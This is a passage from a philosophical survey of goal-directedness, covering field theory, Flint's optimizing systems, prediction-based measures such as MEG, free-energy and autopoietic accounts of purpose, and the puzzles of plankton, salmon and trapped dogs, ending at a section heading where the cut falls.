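McShea and the philosopher Gunnar Babcock have also proposed an explanation of where persistence and plasticity come from. Sea turtles seem to learn the earth's magnetic field around the beach where they hatch, and as adults they use it to return there to breed. If a current carries a turtle off course, the field can still guide it. In *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness* (2023), McShea argues that nearly every goal-directed entity sits inside a larger physical structure of this kind, which he calls a *field*. A torpedo's field is the sound spreading from the ship, and a bacterium's is the chemical gradient. A field covers a wide area and changes slowly compared with the entity, so it can direct the entity from almost any starting point and after almost any push. This explanation also removes the puzzle about future causes, because the turtle responds to the field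 where it is now.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow would have described the torpedo as a loop running from sensor to controller to rudder. McShea agrees about the engineering but thinks this description obscures the role of the sound field. He also holds that a turtle's brain, though necessary, contains no information about where the turtle is until the Earth's magnetic field supplies it.

He offers this as an empirical claim about how such systems work, not as a definition. A self-driving car could in principle follow a list of every turn of the wheel, but the slightest error would ruin the journey. An inertially guided missile is a case in between. It measures its own accelerations, calculates how far it has drifted and corrects its course without any signal from the target. It does not follow a fixed script, but it is hard to say what external field directs it.

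Field theory implies that direction comes from outside the thing directed. McShea applies this to evolution. Rails from Madagascar colonised the island of Aldabra, where there were probably no predators, and evolved into flightless birds. The sea later covered the island and they died out. When the island re-emerged, rails returned and again became flightless. McShea sees the island's ecology as a field that directed the lineage to the same end twice, without anyone intending it.

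A field may explain how an entity finds its way to a goal, but the goal itself depends partly on how the entity is made. In another of McShea's examples, a restaurant's neon sign draws drivers to the restaurant and moths to the sign, while a coyote keeps away from both. The field is the same for all of them, but each responds differently. Rózsahegyi reached a similar conclusion about devices that seek or avoid light.

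McShea himself raises the main objection, that the theory deflates goal-directedness so far that even a ball in a bowl has a goal. He replies that there may be less to goal-directedness than people suppose, and that because it comes in degrees, the ball can rank far below an animal. A fuller measure could include the complexity of the field and how specific a target the entity can follow. The reply is reasonable, but it depends on measures that do not exist yet, since the two existing ones would rank the marble in treacle highest.

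His other reply concerns agency. Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, connect agency with hierarchy and control, and on McShea's account some organisms direct their own parts through fields inside their bodies. In an insect embryo, for example, chemical gradients determine which segments will grow legs. The gradient is inside the embryo but outside the segment it directs. This allows for self-direction, but if "external" means only "larger than the part it directs", the theory no longer implies that an organism's goals come from outside the organism.

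### Convergence despite interference

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) looks at where a whole system ends up. One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of two by starting with a guess of 1 and adjusting it repeatedly. If someone changes the guess to 3 while the program is running, it takes different steps but still ends at 1.41421. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change.

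Flint defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move toward a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*, and continues to do so despite perturbations. A satellite does not qualify, because after a nudge it stays in its new orbit. A capped bottle keeps its water in, but it does not qualify either, because the water starts in the same set of states it ends in, and a drop placed outside does not go back.

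A basin can be smaller than it appears. The square-root program in the essay fails from some starting guesses, although Flint says it works from every number the computer can store. A guess of −1 leads to minus the square root of two. A guess of 100 leads to about −3,900 at the next step, and the numbers then grow without limit.

A ball in a valley is an optimizing system, but a weak one. Flint adds a robot whose task is to get the ball to the bottom. If someone puts a barrier in the way, the robot can lift the ball over it. Flint uses *robustness* to mean how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb and how large they can be. This is closer to tenacity than anything in Lee and McShea's formulas, though it is a way to compare systems and does not give a single score.

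The robot also makes the system more fragile in one respect. A tiny change to its code could break it, or make it push the ball to the highest point instead. Flint calls a system *retargetable* if such a small change can give it a new target without making it less robust. The robot is highly retargetable and the ball alone is not. A tree is in between, because changing the shape of the leaves it grows would require altering the DNA in all its cells.

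Flint always considers the whole system, including the surroundings, and denies that one can always pick out the part that does the optimizing. A tree can grow back from a cut trunk, but no part of it is the optimizer or the thing optimized. This approach suits trees but is less helpful for a torpedo chasing a ship that is trying to escape. The system of torpedo, ship and water may tend toward a collision, but the definition gives us no basis for calling the collision the torpedo's end rather than the ship's.

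Not everyone accepts convergence alone as sufficient. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) discusses a similar theory by the systems theorist Francis Heylighen, who requires a system to be far from equilibrium, as anything that depends on a steady supply of energy is. This requirement excludes the ball in the bowl, but it also excludes the lifelike moving patterns in Lenia, a computer simulation with no obvious equivalent of energy, even though they meet many of the usual criteria. The paper leaves open whether the shape of a basin could be enough for a general measure. *Defining optimization*, a page on a research wiki, still lists finding a formal definition among its core problems.

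### Predicting behaviour from a goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different kind of measure, based on prediction. It uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that attributing goals to a system is justified when it helps to predict what the system will do. The measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much assuming a goal improves those predictions over a random guess.

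In their example, a mouse has cheese on its left or its right and goes toward it 80 per cent of the time. The calculation has these steps:

1. Choose a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a value. Here it is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. Imagine a range of mice with this goal, from the hopeless to the perfect, and find the one that best predicts the real mouse. It goes toward the cheese with probability 0.8.
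3. Score its predictions by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.
4. Subtract the score of a coin toss, ln 0.5 = −0.69. The result is 0.19.

On MacDermott and colleagues' measure, a mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always goes away from the cheese gets the same score, because its behaviour is just as predictable from where the cheese is. They mention that one could give the second mouse a negative score, and Lee and McShea's formula gives it −1.

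The score adds up over successive decisions. If each half second of a bacterium's swimming counts as a decision, a 52.3 per cent bias adds only about 0.001 per decision, but a thousand decisions score about 1, more than the perfect mouse scores for its single choice. MEG therefore measures how much evidence there is of a goal, whereas Lee and McShea's persistence measures how strong the bias is.

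MEG also accounts for how easy a goal is. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a simulated grid, the score of the best strategy for reaching it fell. The score stayed high when they used a computer to search for the utility function that best predicted the strategy's behavior. The best strategies headed for the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal predicted their behavior better than the official one.

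MEG does not test how behaviour changes under interference. A clockwork toy that runs in a straight line and always starts facing the nest would get the maximum score, because on its usual runs it does exactly what an efficient nest-seeker would do. If it were moved half a metre to the left, it would miss the nest, so Flint's definition would exclude it. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure applies to behaviour under the usual conditions, and suggest that interventions might separate true goals from ones that merely happen to fit.

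Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) object to the whole approach in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. If there is no cheese in the maze, a mouse searching for it scores the same as a mouse wandering at random. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, random and optimal behaviour are again indistinguishable. They also ask how anyone could tell the goal of eating cheese from a slightly more specific goal, and conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively.

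The mazes don't show that much, because nothing a mouse does in those conditions could reveal a preference for cheese. A score of zero is correct if it means "no evidence here", and a different maze might provide some. The question about specific goals is harder, but a score that depends on a chosen goal can still be objective, just as a car's speed is objective once we say what it is relative to. The score can't justify the choice of goal.

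Later work tries to separate having a goal from being good at reaching it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares an AI model's performance on a task with the best its abilities would allow. A score of 1 means the model used its abilities fully, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A model can therefore fail at a task and still score 1. A similar measure would give a high score to the patient whose hand swings past the glass, who would do badly on Lee and McShea's formulas despite trying as hard as possible.

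*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares the moves of AI agents in a grid with the best possible moves. The agents chose fewer optimal moves as the grids got larger and the obstacles denser. They could have been less persistent in pursuing the goal, or the problem could have been harder, and the count of optimal moves isn't enough to tell which. The study therefore also examines the agents' internal representations.

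### The free-energy proposal

In *Carving teleology at its joints*, Beni and Friston (2024) try to distinguish kinds of goal-directedness as well as degrees. They use the free energy principle, which describes an organism as if it had a *generative model*, a set of probabilities for what it will sense given the state of the world. The *surprisal* of an observation is the negative natural logarithm of its probability. If an animal's model gives its normal temperature a probability of 0.9 and a fever 0.01, the surprisal is about 0.1 for the normal temperature and 4.6 for the fever.

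Free energy is surprisal plus a penalty for inaccurate beliefs about what caused the observation. An overheated animal can reduce free energy by correctly inferring that it is hot, or by moving into the shade. Moving into the shade returns the animal to the temperature its model predicted, so this process is related to Wiener's negative feedback.

This description fits so many systems that it can't by itself distinguish an animal from the weather. Beni and Friston distinguish them by *temporal depth*, which is how far a system's model extends into the past and future. Some systems reduce free energy only from moment to moment. Others can model what would happen if they acted differently and choose between those futures. Beni and Friston reserve full agency for this second group, so people can have goals in their sense and the weather cannot.

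This distinction is sensible, but it doesn't measure how persistent a system is. Someone may plan a walk home in detail and give up when it starts to rain, while a marble in a bowl plans nothing and returns after every push. A deep model might help a system persist by letting it find a way around an obstacle before reaching it, or might lead the system to conclude that persisting isn't worth the effort.

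### What the researcher must supply

Each of these approaches gives an answer only after someone has filled in part of it.

| Approach | How the goal enters | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and McShea | as a known location or state | the boundaries, and the odds of a good move by chance |
| Flint | as a small set of target states | the limits of the system, and which perturbations to try |
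| MacDermott and colleagues | as a utility function, or a set of variables it may depend on | which events count as decisions, and the ability to run other strategies in the same environment |
| *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* | as the task given to the AI model | an estimate of the AI model's abilities |
| Beni and Friston | as the states the system's model makes probable | the generative model, and a division between the system and its surroundings |

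Observing a system can help infer its goal. With Flint's definition, an observer can release the system from many places and note where it settles, though this fails if the system never reaches its goal. MacDermott and colleagues' search can pick the best utility function from a class, but it will miss any goal that depends on a variable left out of that class. If the class is wide enough to include goals about the system's own actions, however, any system that follows a fixed rule gets the maximum score, because its goal could be to do exactly what it does. The clockwork toy would get a perfect score for the goal of running in a straight line, even after someone turned it away from the nest.

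## The view that purpose comes from a system's need to maintain itself

Every measure of goal-directedness described so far depends on an observer to supply a goal, or at least a list of possible goals. Some philosophers and biologists think that a living thing already has a goal of its own. It must keep renewing its body or it will stop existing, so some outcomes are good for it and others are bad, regardless of any observer. On this view, the clockwork toy has no goal of its own, however well one can predict its path, because nothing happens to the toy if it misses the nest.

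### Jonas's critique of cybernetics

In a 1953 essay, the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas attacked the theory of Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow for confusing serving a purpose with having one. A torpedo serves the navy's purpose of sinking ships. The 1943 paper called it "intrinsically purposeful" because of its steering, but Jonas thought the steering only made it serve the navy's purpose better.

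Feedback connects an animal's senses to its movements, but Jonas argued that the animal also cares how things turn out, and feels this concern as hunger, fear or some other emotion. A guinea pig on a lawn detects that it is away from its nest and moves back, much as a torpedo might correct its course, but the guinea pig is also afraid. A theory that mentions only detection and correction leaves out why the end matters to the animal.

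Jonas traced this concern to metabolism, the constant exchange of matter and energy that keeps an organism alive, rather than to an extra ingredient like a soul. A machine with feedback, such as a torpedo, still exists when it is switched off, but an organism has to keep up this exchange to exist. Weber and Varela (2002), in *Life after Kant*, quote his later remark that organisms are "things whose existence is their own achievement". This condition is called *precariousness*, which means that a system stops existing unless its own activity keeps renewing it. A stone isn't precarious because it lasts without doing anything.

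The contrast has exceptions. A dormant seed's metabolism nearly stops, and a frozen embryo's stops altogether but can resume years later. Jonas could say that a frozen embryo is only potentially alive, but that makes it rather like the torpedo in its warehouse, which is also inactive but can still be put to use.

His argument can be set out like this:

1. A thing has a purpose, and doesn't merely serve one, only if it matters to that thing whether it reaches the end.
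2. Feedback between sensing and movement can occur in something to which nothing matters.
3. So feedback is not enough for having a purpose.
4. An organism goes on existing only if its metabolism continues, which depends partly on what the organism does.
5. If a thing's existence depends on its own activity in this way, the results of that activity matter to it.
6. So organisms meet the requirement in premise 1.

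A behavioural theorist would reject premise 1, but the argument depends mostly on premise 5. "Matters to it" may mean only that the results affect whether the thing survives, in which case premise 5 is plainly true, but also true of a candle flame. Or it may mean that the thing has some stake in surviving that resembles caring. Jonas needed the second meaning, but saying that a bacterium has such a stake is a bold claim. The argument also doesn't show that *only* organisms have purposes, because it doesn't rule out that something could matter to a thing for another reason.

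Jonas defended the stronger meaning by appealing to the experience of being alive. People know from the inside what it is to want to go on living, and he thought this let them recognise the same striving in other creatures. Hverven and Netland (2021), in *Projection or encounter?*, reconstruct several ideas behind this. Natural science excludes purposes by method, so it hasn't discovered that there are none. Anyone who denies that purposes exist acts purposefully in doing so, which contradicts the denial. And since humans evolved from other animals, it would be strange if purposes began with us.

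The point about denial shows at most that people have purposes. The point about evolution extends them to other animals but doesn't establish how far. *Biological agency* (DiFrisco and Gawne, 2025) criticises a similar argument that simple organisms are agents to a small degree. Birds evolved flight gradually from wingless ancestors, but it doesn't help to say that those ancestors could fly a little. Caring about one's own survival might likewise have appeared only in some lineages, long after metabolism did.

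### From natural purposes to autopoiesis

The link Jonas draws between life and purpose goes back to Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Judgment* (1790). Kant called an organism a *natural purpose*, meaning something that is "both cause and effect of itself". One of his examples was a tree, which produces leaves that in turn keep it alive. Repeatedly stripping off the leaves will kill it. The parts of the tree are for one another and for the whole tree. A watch, by contrast, is for telling someone the time. One of its wheels moves another without producing it, and the watch can't replace a wheel that falls out.

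Kant did not count usefulness to something else as a purpose of this kind. According to Weber and Varela, he firmly rejected the common explanation of his day that rivers exist so that people can navigate them. He thought that people can't help judging organisms as purposes, but can't know whether nature really works that way. He doubted that any future Newton would explain a blade of grass by mechanical laws.

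Weber and Varela think that biology now allows a bolder answer, based on a theory that Varela and his fellow Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana developed in the early 1970s. They called a self-producing system *autopoietic*. Such a system is a network of processes that make and break down components. The components have to do two things:

- keep regenerating the network that produces them, and
- make the system a distinct unit in its surroundings.

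A cell is the standard case. Its metabolism produces a membrane, and the membrane holds the metabolism together.

For Weber and Varela, a system like this already has the purpose of maintaining its own identity, and its surroundings get their meaning from that purpose. Sucrose, for example, becomes food only when a bacterium swims toward a higher concentration of it and uses it to maintain itself. A sugar that the bacterium could detect but not use would not be food for it.

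This argument moves very quickly from self-production to purpose. The tree and the cell do have an unusual organisation, which explains why their parts seem to be for the whole in a way that a watch's parts are not. But a process can be circular without having a purpose. Even Bich and Arnellos, who are sympathetic to the general approach, agree that autopoietic theory is too abstract and doesn't explain all it sets out to.

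### From self-maintenance to norms

A norm in this debate is a standard by which something can go well or badly. A falling stone can't fall incorrectly, but a heart can beat badly. Defenders of the need-based view think that such standards follow from the way an organism keeps itself in existence. For a single cell, the derivation runs as follows:

1. The cell's metabolism makes its membrane and the enzymes that speed up its reactions.
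2. The membrane holds the enzymes and fuel close together, which lets the metabolism continue.
3. The membrane and the enzymes wear out, so the cell has to keep replacing them.
4. If the metabolism slows down too much, the replacements stop, and before long there is no cell.
5. The cell's activity therefore maintains the conditions on which that activity depends. Some events help to keep this circle going and others threaten to break it.
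6. Events of the first kind are good for the cell, and events of the second kind are bad for it.

The first five steps are ordinary cell biology. If the sixth follows from them, the standard comes from the cell. Ashby chose the homeostat's limits, but the minimum amount of fuel a cell needs does not depend on an observer's choice.

Barandiaran and Rama (2025), in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, apply the same reasoning to the parts of a body. The liver, lungs and blood vessels can keep working only if the heart pumps blood, and the heart depends on them in turn. The heart is therefore supposed to pump. The rest of the body also determines how fast the heart should pump, and how fast someone should breathe after two minutes without air. A heart that beats at the wrong rate is failing by a standard that depends on the other organs now, not on what hearts did in the past.

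The derivation so far allows a system to fail only by ceasing to exist, as Di Paolo pointed out in 2005. By the definition of autopoiesis, a cell either produces itself or it doesn't, so a starving cell is as autopoietic as a well-fed one until it dies.

Suppose a cell has 10 units of fuel, burns 1 unit a minute and takes in 0.5. It will run out after 20 minutes. A cell that is merely self-producing could behave the same way in the nineteenth minute as in the first. Another cell in the same place responds to its falling fuel. After 12 minutes, with 4 units left, it swims to a spot where it takes in 1.5 units a minute, and by the twenty-fourth minute it has 10 units again.

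Di Paolo called the second cell's capacity *adaptivity*. An adaptive system can, at least in some circumstances, distinguish changes that are taking it toward the limits of survival from those that are taking it away, and it acts to turn the first kind into the second. Things can then go better or worse for the system while it is still alive.

Adaptivity makes the account more plausible but also brings back the kind of mechanism Jonas thought insufficient. A cell that detects falling fuel and moves until the fuel rises uses negative feedback, with a trigger much like one of Ashby's critical states. The need-based view adds that the regulating system stops existing if the regulation fails.

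Step 6 remains the difficult one. Someone could accept all the biology and still ask why continuing to exist counts as success. When a doctor tells a patient to take a pill in order to live, the patient has a reason to take it because they want to live, but a cell presumably wants nothing. A defender may reply that "good for the cell" just means "helps to keep the cell going". That definition makes step 6 true, but step 6 then adds only a name for what step 5 already described, not the concern that Jonas was looking for.

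### Flames, hurricanes and death

If purpose requires only that a system stay in a certain condition, then self-maintenance looks like one more stable state. Ashby would have called both a living cell and a pendulum stable.

Barandiaran and Rama recognise a related problem with defining a goal as whatever a system settles into. By that definition, the main goal of every animal would be to die. DiFrisco and Gawne make a similar point against defining goals by persistence and plasticity, since animals and plants tend toward death from many starting points and despite many disturbances. Most living things also tend to stay in contact with the ground, but calling this their goal isn't helpful.

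The natural reply is that staying alive requires constant work. A marble at the bottom of a bowl will stay there if nothing happens, and a dead rat at room temperature will stay dead. A living rat, however, soon dies if its metabolism stops. Because a dead rat no longer maintains itself, self-maintenance gives a reason to treat death as a failure, which stability alone does not.

But this reply also applies to some things that few people would say have purposes. A candle flame vaporises the wax that feeds it and draws in fresh air. A hurricane draws in moist air across a warm sea, and the vapour condenses and releases heat that draws in more air. Both maintain some of the conditions they depend on. Landfall cuts a hurricane off from the warm water that helps to keep it going, yet it seems odd to say that landfall is *bad for* the hurricane, except as a figure of speech.

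Matteo Mossio and Leonardo Bich (2017) require a more demanding kind of organisation, which they call *closure of constraints*. A constraint channels a process without being used up by it, at least over the time the process takes, as an artery channels blood. Closure means that the constraints in a system depend on one another. For example, the heart moves blood through the arteries, and the arteries bring the heart the oxygen it needs. The water cycle is circular but lacks closure, because the hillside that channels rain downhill doesn't depend on the rain for its existence. A candle flame also lacks closure, because it doesn't make its own wick.

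| System | Its existence depends on its activity | It regulates that activity | It makes its own working parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marble in a bowl | no | no | no |
| Torpedo | no | yes | no |
| Candle flame | yes | no | no |
| Homeostat that burns out if a magnet stays past 45 degrees | yes | yes | no |
| Bacterium | yes | yes | yes |

The bacterium is the only entry with all three features, so the need-based view can distinguish it from the others. It is less clear why the third column should make such a difference. Making its own enzymes gives a bacterium more ways to fail than the homeostat has, but both are destroyed if regulation breaks down. If the homeostat's destruction doesn't matter to the homeostat, having more parts to maintain doesn't obviously make the bacterium's destruction matter to the bacterium.

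In *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) do treat self-production as important. Organisms must continuously counteract entropy, and they can synthesise their own chemical components and reproduce. Soto and Sonnenschein conclude that machines are unlikely to develop even minimal agency of their own, and that any agency they seem to have reflects the people who made them. That conclusion is plausible for a torpedo. But an argument based on what machines are made of doesn't rule out a machine that could replace its own parts, and an argument based on who made them seems to concern only where an end came from.

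DiFrisco and Gawne object more generally that an organism's capacity for goal-directed behaviour explains nothing and itself needs explaining. In their view, except in minds that can set themselves new goals, natural selection explains the capacity, and feedback mechanisms produce the behaviour in each individual. Anyone who says that organisms have goals beyond this should show that the idea leads to different goals or predictions, and they argue that nobody has done so.

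In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, the science writer Philip Ball accepts that anyone who claimed that neither mechanisms nor natural selection could explain agency would need strong proof, but he thinks their criticism covers too many views. The need-based view, at least, doesn't have to make that claim. Natural selection may explain why an animal releases adrenaline when its glucose falls, while its tissues' need for glucose explains why the fall is bad for it today.

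The demand for predictions is harder to avoid. In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda proposes that a scientific account of agency should give agency a place among causes and show that explanations need it. The derivation of norms from self-maintenance seems to meet the first requirement fairly well, since everything in it up to step 5 is a causal relation. It has trouble meeting the second, because one could describe how a cell feeds itself without mentioning that food is good for it.

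### Purposes beyond metabolism

Much of what people do has no obvious connection with staying alive. Barandiaran and Rama imagine a guest at a party who wants ginger ale in a particular glass. Iced tea would relieve the guest's thirst just as well, but the guest looks for ginger ale in the fridge and the pantry, tries a shop, and then finds it in a café.

They explain such behaviour by a second kind of self-maintenance. A habit guides a person's actions, and each time the person acts on it, it becomes stronger. A single habit is more like a parasite than a person. But many habits that support and depend on one another can make up a way of life, which has its own conditions for continuing. An action can then succeed or fail by the standard of that way of life, even if it doesn't affect the body's survival.

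Goals lie between single movements and this overall organisation. Barandiaran and Rama compare a goal to a hollow in an elastic blanket with a ball rolling on it. The ball moves toward the hollow, but its weight also changes the shape of the blanket, and once the ball arrives, the hollow disappears and others form. The bottom of a bowl, by contrast, stays in the same place however often a marble reaches it.

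Goals are also nested. To have the drink as they like it, the guest needs both the ginger ale and the glass, but if they can't get ginger ale in one place, they can try another. If they can't get it anywhere, they have to give up that goal and find another way to satisfy the larger one, such as feeling at ease at the party.

Behaviour has to meet conditions at every stage to count as purposeful:

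- **At the start,** the goal must shape the action. If someone happens to find a 50-euro note in the street, the walk was not for the sake of finding it, although bending down to pick it up is for the sake of getting it.
- **Along the way,** the agent must be able to make up for disturbances and try other methods when something blocks the first.
- **At the end,** success should lead on to something else. Failure should lead either to another attempt that takes the failure into account or to giving up the goal in a way that affects what the agent does next.

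The last condition changes the significance of persistence. Someone who keeps knocking on a door may have a good reason, because it often takes several knocks to get an answer, whereas a faulty washing machine that keeps repeating the same programme has no such reason. If an agent carries on after reaching its goal, we also have grounds to doubt that it was acting for that goal. Russell had already made stopping at the goal the first of his marks, and Barandiaran and Rama acknowledge his influence.

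Their main case is a mistake that infants make between about 8 and 12 months. An experimenter hides a toy at place A while the infant watches, and the infant finds it. After at least three such trials, the experimenter hides the toy at place B, again in full view. If the infant then has to wait a few seconds before searching, it searches at A. Some infants repeat the mistake over five to seven trials.

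Barandiaran and Rama argue that the infant is pursuing the toy, and that a habit of going to A competes with the memory of seeing it at B, although a simple count of searches would suggest persistent pursuit of place A. Infants look at the people around them more often just after searching in the wrong place, which suggests that they expected to find something. They also do much better if they sit for the A trials and stand for the B trials, as one might expect if the error comes partly from a practised movement. The argument makes persuasive use of the distinction between persisting in an act and persisting toward an end.

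The infants are weaker evidence for the full set of conditions. Barandiaran and Rama found no study of what infants do when an obstacle blocks their search in this task, so they rely on experiments with slopes, cliffs and stairs. Few researchers have studied how infants give up, and Barandiaran and Rama's evidence that some infants go straight from A to B after failing is what psychologists told them.

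Self-maintenance also seems mostly irrelevant to the ginger ale example. A delivery robot that went from shop to shop and returned when every shop had run out might meet most of the conditions. Barandiaran and Rama exclude such a robot because its failures have no consequences for it. That reason comes from their theory of precarious organisation, and an observer could not discover it by watching the robot shop. If a network of habits can have its own needs, they would also have to explain why a robot whose habits faded without use could not have such needs.

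### Need and persistence

On the need-based view, an organism persists because it has something to lose, so its persistence should rise and fall with its need. A thirsty antelope should walk further to reach the river than one that has just drunk, and it should stop drinking once it has had enough. A torpedo, by contrast, pursues a noisy ship that is already sinking just as it would any other. The torpedo may be more purposeful than the antelope by a measure that counts only moves toward the target, but on the need-based view the antelope shows as much purpose when it stops drinking as when it walks to the river.

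Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, also hold that timing is essential. A goal-directed action must happen when, and only when, the organism needs it, and must be neither too weak nor too strong. They reach this standard by assuming that organisms have survival goals, such as getting food and stopping blood loss, and asking what actions must be like to achieve them, rather than by deriving it from self-maintenance.

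Hill and colleagues found that a system's need rarely starts or stops the action that meets it. When a blood vessel tears, it exposes a protein called collagen. Cell fragments called platelets respond to a short repeated sequence of amino acids on the collagen and start to form a clot. They have no receptor for the injury itself. Hill and colleagues call a signal like this sequence a *marker*. Similarly, an animal stops eating partly because its stomach has stretched. Nutrients can take hours to reach its tissues, so if it ate until they had enough, it would eat far too much.

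Persistence should therefore follow the markers of need more closely than need itself. If a balloon stretched an animal's stomach, the animal might stop eating while its tissues were starving. Platelets can respond to the same collagen sequence on a fatty deposit in an artery and form a clot that blocks the artery. Hill and colleagues count this as a mistake, because there was no injury to repair. They also count it as a mistake when an immune system attacks the body's own cells. Its goal is still to destroy infections, although it consistently destroys the body. Under a theory that inferred the goal from the behaviour, this would be hard to count as a mistake.

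An animal's persistence may not match its need for other reasons too. A starving animal needs food more than a hungry one but may be too weak to search for it. An antelope that sees lions at the river may turn back because it also needs to avoid being eaten. The prediction is therefore best understood as being about effort, given what the animal can still do and what else it needs. An engineer could also make a robot search harder for its charger as its battery ran down, so the prediction isn't unique to living things. A link between need and effort would support the need-based view, but we would have to know why the link existed.

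### Ends that do not serve survival

Male antechinuses, small Australian marsupials, mate so frantically in the breeding season that they develop anaemia, heavy parasite loads and bleeding in the gut. This extremely persistent behaviour soon kills them. DiFrisco and Gawne report that males kept away from females live longer.

A defender of this view could say that the self that has to survive is sometimes larger than the individual. Hill and colleagues, who accept that not every goal extends the individual's life, mention that self-sacrifice may help a colony survive. This works reasonably well for a bee that dies defending its hive. It is less convincing for the antechinus, because a lineage has no metabolism and doesn't hold itself together as a hive does. It fails for a person who drowns trying to save a stranger.

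Jonas didn't think that living things aim only to last. Weber and Varela quote his remark that if permanence were all that mattered, "life should not have started out in the first place". Stones last much longer than living things do. Jonas was concerned with what kind of existence a creature maintains, and in Barandiaran and Rama's version that could be a way of life that includes loyalties and commitments. Someone on hunger strike may then be maintaining one identity at the expense of another. The danger is that any behaviour could count as maintaining some identity, and the view would no longer rule anything out.

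It seems better to separate what allows a creature to have ends from what those ends are. Perhaps only a precarious being can have purposes, although some of them don't help it survive. This would keep Jonas's contrast between the guinea pig and the torpedo, but we could no longer use self-maintenance to determine which end a creature is pursuing, or whether it has made a mistake in pursuing it.

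Some insects lay their eggs on car bonnets, apparently because the shiny surface looks like water. The eggs are lost, but the insect is no worse off than if it had found a pond. DiFrisco and Gawne hold that the behaviour is directed at water because of past natural selection. A defender of the need-based view would probably also want to call it a mistake, but it isn't a mistake by the standard of the insect's own survival.

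The prediction about persistence also becomes weaker. A male antechinus keeps mating as its condition worsens, when its need to maintain itself should make it rest. One could say that it needs to mate, but not in the sense of need that Jonas took from metabolism.

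## The view that purpose lies in an inner goal state or a causal history

An observer who watched insects lay their eggs on car bonnets might conclude that they were looking for car bonnets. To say that they were looking for water, we need a fact that neither their behaviour nor their survival provides. That fact could be something inside the insect that stands for water, or something in the past, such as the many generations in which a shiny surface usually was water. The main argument for both kinds of theory is that behavioural definitions handle such cases badly.

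### Ends that do not exist

Okasha argues against behavioural definitions with the case of a salmon that swims upriver toward the stream where it hatched, which has dried up since the salmon left. The salmon seems to have the same goal as in any other year, although no route leads to it. *Teleology* gives the example of scientists who search for a chemical element that does not exist.

Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that purposeful behaviour needs signals from the goal at some time. The salmon meet this condition because they learn the smell of their home stream when young, before they leave it. But the element never sent a signal, because it doesn't exist, so Scheffler's objection about searches for non-existent things still stands.

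A behavioural theorist could stop requiring signals and instead ask what the searcher would do in other circumstances. Scheffler imagined a dog trapped in a cave, pawing at the door. It never gets out, but presumably it would if someone opened the door. *Teleology* points out that it might be freezing outside. If the dog felt the cold when the door opened and decided to stay, this test would imply that it had never been trying to leave.

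There are several ways to repair the test:

- *The dog would leave if the door opened and its goal did not change.* This uses the word "goal" to define what having a goal is.
- *The dog would leave under normal conditions.* As with the cat at the mousehole, it is hard to say which conditions count without assuming the goal.
- *The dog would leave if certain properties of its brain and body stayed the same for long enough.* Tugby adapts this repair from the philosopher David Lewis's work on properties such as fragility. It deals with the dog's change of mind, but not with interference from outside.

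Tugby's example of outside interference is a bird of prey that regularly wounds its prey without killing it, perhaps because unusual shadows confuse the bird. Nothing inside the bird changes during the attack, yet under the test, wounding is its goal. The example isn't decisive, because an observer could change the lighting or check whether the bird stops attacking once it has wounded something.

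The third repair has a more basic weakness as a behavioural definition. It has to specify which properties of the dog's brain must stay the same, and the natural answer is the ones that make the dog want to leave. *Teleology* raises the question of whether the dog has the goal because it would go through an open door, or would go through an open door because it has the goal. The second seems more natural. If it is right, the dog's goal is already a fact about the dog while the door is shut.

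### One track and several ends

Successful behaviour can also fit more than one goal. The philosopher Larry Wright discussed freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water during the day. He said their goal is to keep the light around them fairly constant, while the function of this behaviour, the benefit that explains why they do it, is to keep their oxygen supply constant. He thought experiments with artificial light could show what the goal was.

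Suppose, using hypothetical numbers, that light halves with every 2 metres of depth and the plankton settle where it has dropped to 1 unit. In ordinary sunlight, that depth also happens to have the best oxygen level.

| Conditions | Depth where light is 1 unit | Depth with best oxygen | Where plankton settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning, 4 units of light at the surface | 4 m | 4 m | 4 m |
| Noon, 16 units at the surface | 8 m | 8 m | 8 m |
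| Noon, with a cloth blocking three-quarters of the light and pumps keeping the oxygen as it was | 4 m | 8 m | 4 m |

The cloth lets us tell whether the plankton's goal is a certain level of light or a certain level of oxygen, because it moves the right light to a new depth and leaves the right oxygen where it was. We could not tell by watching the plankton on ordinary days, however many days we watched.

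Okasha accepts that a behaviour's goal and its function can differ, but corrects the biology. Light is the main cue for the plankton's movements, while the benefit is more likely to be something that accompanies dim light, such as avoiding predators. This makes the experiment harder to interpret because fish also see less under the cloth, so the plankton would be expected at 4 metres whether their goal was to stay in dim light or to stay hidden.

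An experimenter might separate these goals by using a lamp whose colour the fish can see and the plankton cannot. Suppose the plankton stay where they are and the fish eat them. One could say that the plankton were aiming for what they sensed as dim light and found it, or that they were trying to hide and made a mistake. The plankton are at the same depth on both descriptions, so further measurements of depth won't help us choose between them.

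The behavioural method is therefore good at separating goals that lead to different places, but it has trouble telling the pursuit of a sign from the pursuit of what the sign usually indicates. Which of the two counts as the goal may be partly a matter of convention. If dim light protected the plankton's ancestors from fish, both the dim light and the protection helped them survive. Okasha suggests that calling one effect in such a chain "the" function involves a decision about how to divide the chain, and that the same is probably true of "the" goal.

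### When persistence counts against purpose

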